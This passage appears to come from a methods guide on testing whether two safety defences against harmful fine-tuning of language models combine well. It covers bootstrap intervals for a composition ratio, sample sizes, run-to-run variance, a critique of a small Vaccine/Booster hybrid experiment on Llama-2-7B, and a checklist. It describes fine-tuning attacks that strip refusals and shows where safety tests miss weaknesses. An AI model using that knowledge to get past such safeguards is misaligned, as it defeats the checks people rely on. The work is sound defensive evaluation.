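Sampling answers repeatedly from one trained model is not a substitute for repeating the training. Meng and colleagues averaged each safety score over three rounds of sampling, but trained each combination only once.

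The product benchmark becomes easier to test as a single number:

*R* = (HFD × H0) / (HF × HD)

If *R* is 1, the pair meets the benchmark exactly. Below 1 it does better, and above 1 it does worse. The tester can get an interval for *R* by resampling (a bootstrap):

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Use the same draw in all four arms.
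2. Draw training runs with replacement in each arm. If the arms share customer uploads, draw the matching runs together.
3. Recalculate the four scores and *R*.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

With only three training runs per arm, this method underestimates the variance between runs by about a third on average, so five to ten runs per arm would be better. If an arm produces no harmful answers, *R* may be zero or undefined, and the tester should report the difference between HFD and the benchmark instead.

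A developer that releases weights can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. Repeating only the safeguard and the attack gives a useful uncertainty interval, but it applies only to those pretrained models. Another pair trained on the same two corpora might give different results.

The confidence interval for *R* will often be wide. If we treat the arms as independent and ignore variation between training runs, the standard error of ln *R* is roughly the square root of the sum, over the four arms, of (1 − *p*)/(*np*), where *p* is the harmful rate and *n* is the number of prompts. For the earlier invented scores of 60, 20, 15 and 5, *R* is 1. With 1,000 prompts per arm, its 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 1.40, so the pair could leave anywhere from 29% less harm than predicted to 40% more. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either way would take about 3,400 prompts per arm.

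The same calculation applies to Ham and colleagues' hardest mathematics upload, where the filter with Booster seemed to meet the benchmark. For 1,000 prompts, *R* is 0.95 with an interval from about 0.47 to 1.94, so the harm could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the predicted amount.

### How many prompts and how many runs

A developer may only want to know whether adding a defence lowers the harmful rate from 4% to 2%. With different prompts in each arm, a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of prompts per arm is

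*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.04, *p*₂ is 0.02 and *p̄* is their average, 0.03. This gives about 1,140 prompts per arm, before accounting for any variation between training runs.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, every prompt that gets a harmful answer from the safer model also gets one from the other model, and about 390 prompts are enough for a test that compares the models prompt by prompt. If the two models give harmful answers independently of each other, sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number. A tester who can't predict the overlap should plan for 1,140 prompts.

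Variation between training runs can matter more than the number of prompts. Suppose each arm's true harmful rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 1,140 prompts and one run per arm, the chance of detecting the drop from 4% to 2% is then about 24%, compared with 80% without this variation. Even unlimited prompts would raise it only to 29%. A test that ignored the variation would report a significant difference about 38% of the time even if both arms had the same average rate of 3%.

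### The Vaccine and Booster hybrid

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* illustrates how little a small test can establish, and it states most of the necessary caveats. Each training step of its hybrid method adds Vaccine's gradient to the gradient of Booster's penalty and takes about four passes through the model instead of one.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with the hybrid, Vaccine alone and Booster alone. In the main comparison, all three models refused all ten test prompts before the attack, which fine-tuned them on 500 harmful examples. The table also includes a second run of the hybrid with identical settings:

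| Method | Refusals after the attack | Keyword harm score, before and after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 26, 26 | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 27, 19 | 0.401 |
| Hybrid | 20% | 24, 20 | 0.315 |
| Hybrid, second run | 40% | 32, 20 | 0.329 |

The first hybrid run did worse than either defence alone on refusals, which looks like a conflict between them, but it did better than both on OpenAI's moderation score (lower is safer), which looks like successful composition.

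The refusal rates come from too few prompts to support a conclusion. Booster refused five of ten prompts (50%) and the hybrid refused two (20%). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.35, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the two models were equally likely to refuse. The 95% interval for Booster's rate runs from 24% to 76%. Training the hybrid again doubled its refusals, and comparing Booster with that second run gives a *p* of 1.00. The researchers estimate that separating 50% from 20% would take roughly 40 prompts per method, and separating 50% from 40% several hundred.

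The moderation scores are only slightly more informative. The two hybrid runs had similar scores, but each score is an average over ten answers. If one answer's score dropped from 0.9 to 0, the average would fall by 0.09, more than the 0.086 gap between Booster and the first hybrid run.

The keyword score is a poor measure of harm. It adds ten points for each listed word in an answer, up to 100, and the list includes "harm", "illegal" and "address". A polite refusal that contains all three words scores 30, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0. In the first hybrid run, the keyword score improved even though refusals fell from 100% to 20%.

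The researchers call the trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect. They still advise providers to choose between the methods by whether they value safer content or firmer refusals more, but ten prompts are too few to support that advice. The experiment also had no filter, so it can't show whether either defence would add anything to a filtered pipeline.

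### Checklist for a claim that two layers compose

| What to look for | The error it catches |
|---|---|
| Results for all four arms, on the same prompts | Crediting the second layer with harm that the first had already removed |
| Harmful training examples that passed the stated filter | Crediting the defence with examples it would never have received |
| An attack tuned separately in each arm, with equal effort | Mistaking resistance to one learning rate or schedule for general resistance |
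| Full, low-rank and harmless-data fine-tuning, and an attack on both layers together | Missing a weakness because the test covered too few attacks |
| The worst attack beside the average | Hiding a successful attack among many failures |
| Human checks of the judge in every arm | Mistaking false alarms or changes of wording for changes in harm |
| Written tasks and harmless requests | Counting a broken or overcautious model as safe |
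| A separate score for each kind of harm | Letting a gain on one subject hide a loss on another |
| Several training runs, and an interval that covers runs and prompts | Mistaking a lucky run for a real effect |
| An interval for *R* narrow enough to rule out a serious shortfall | Treating a failure to detect conflict as proof that the layers compose |
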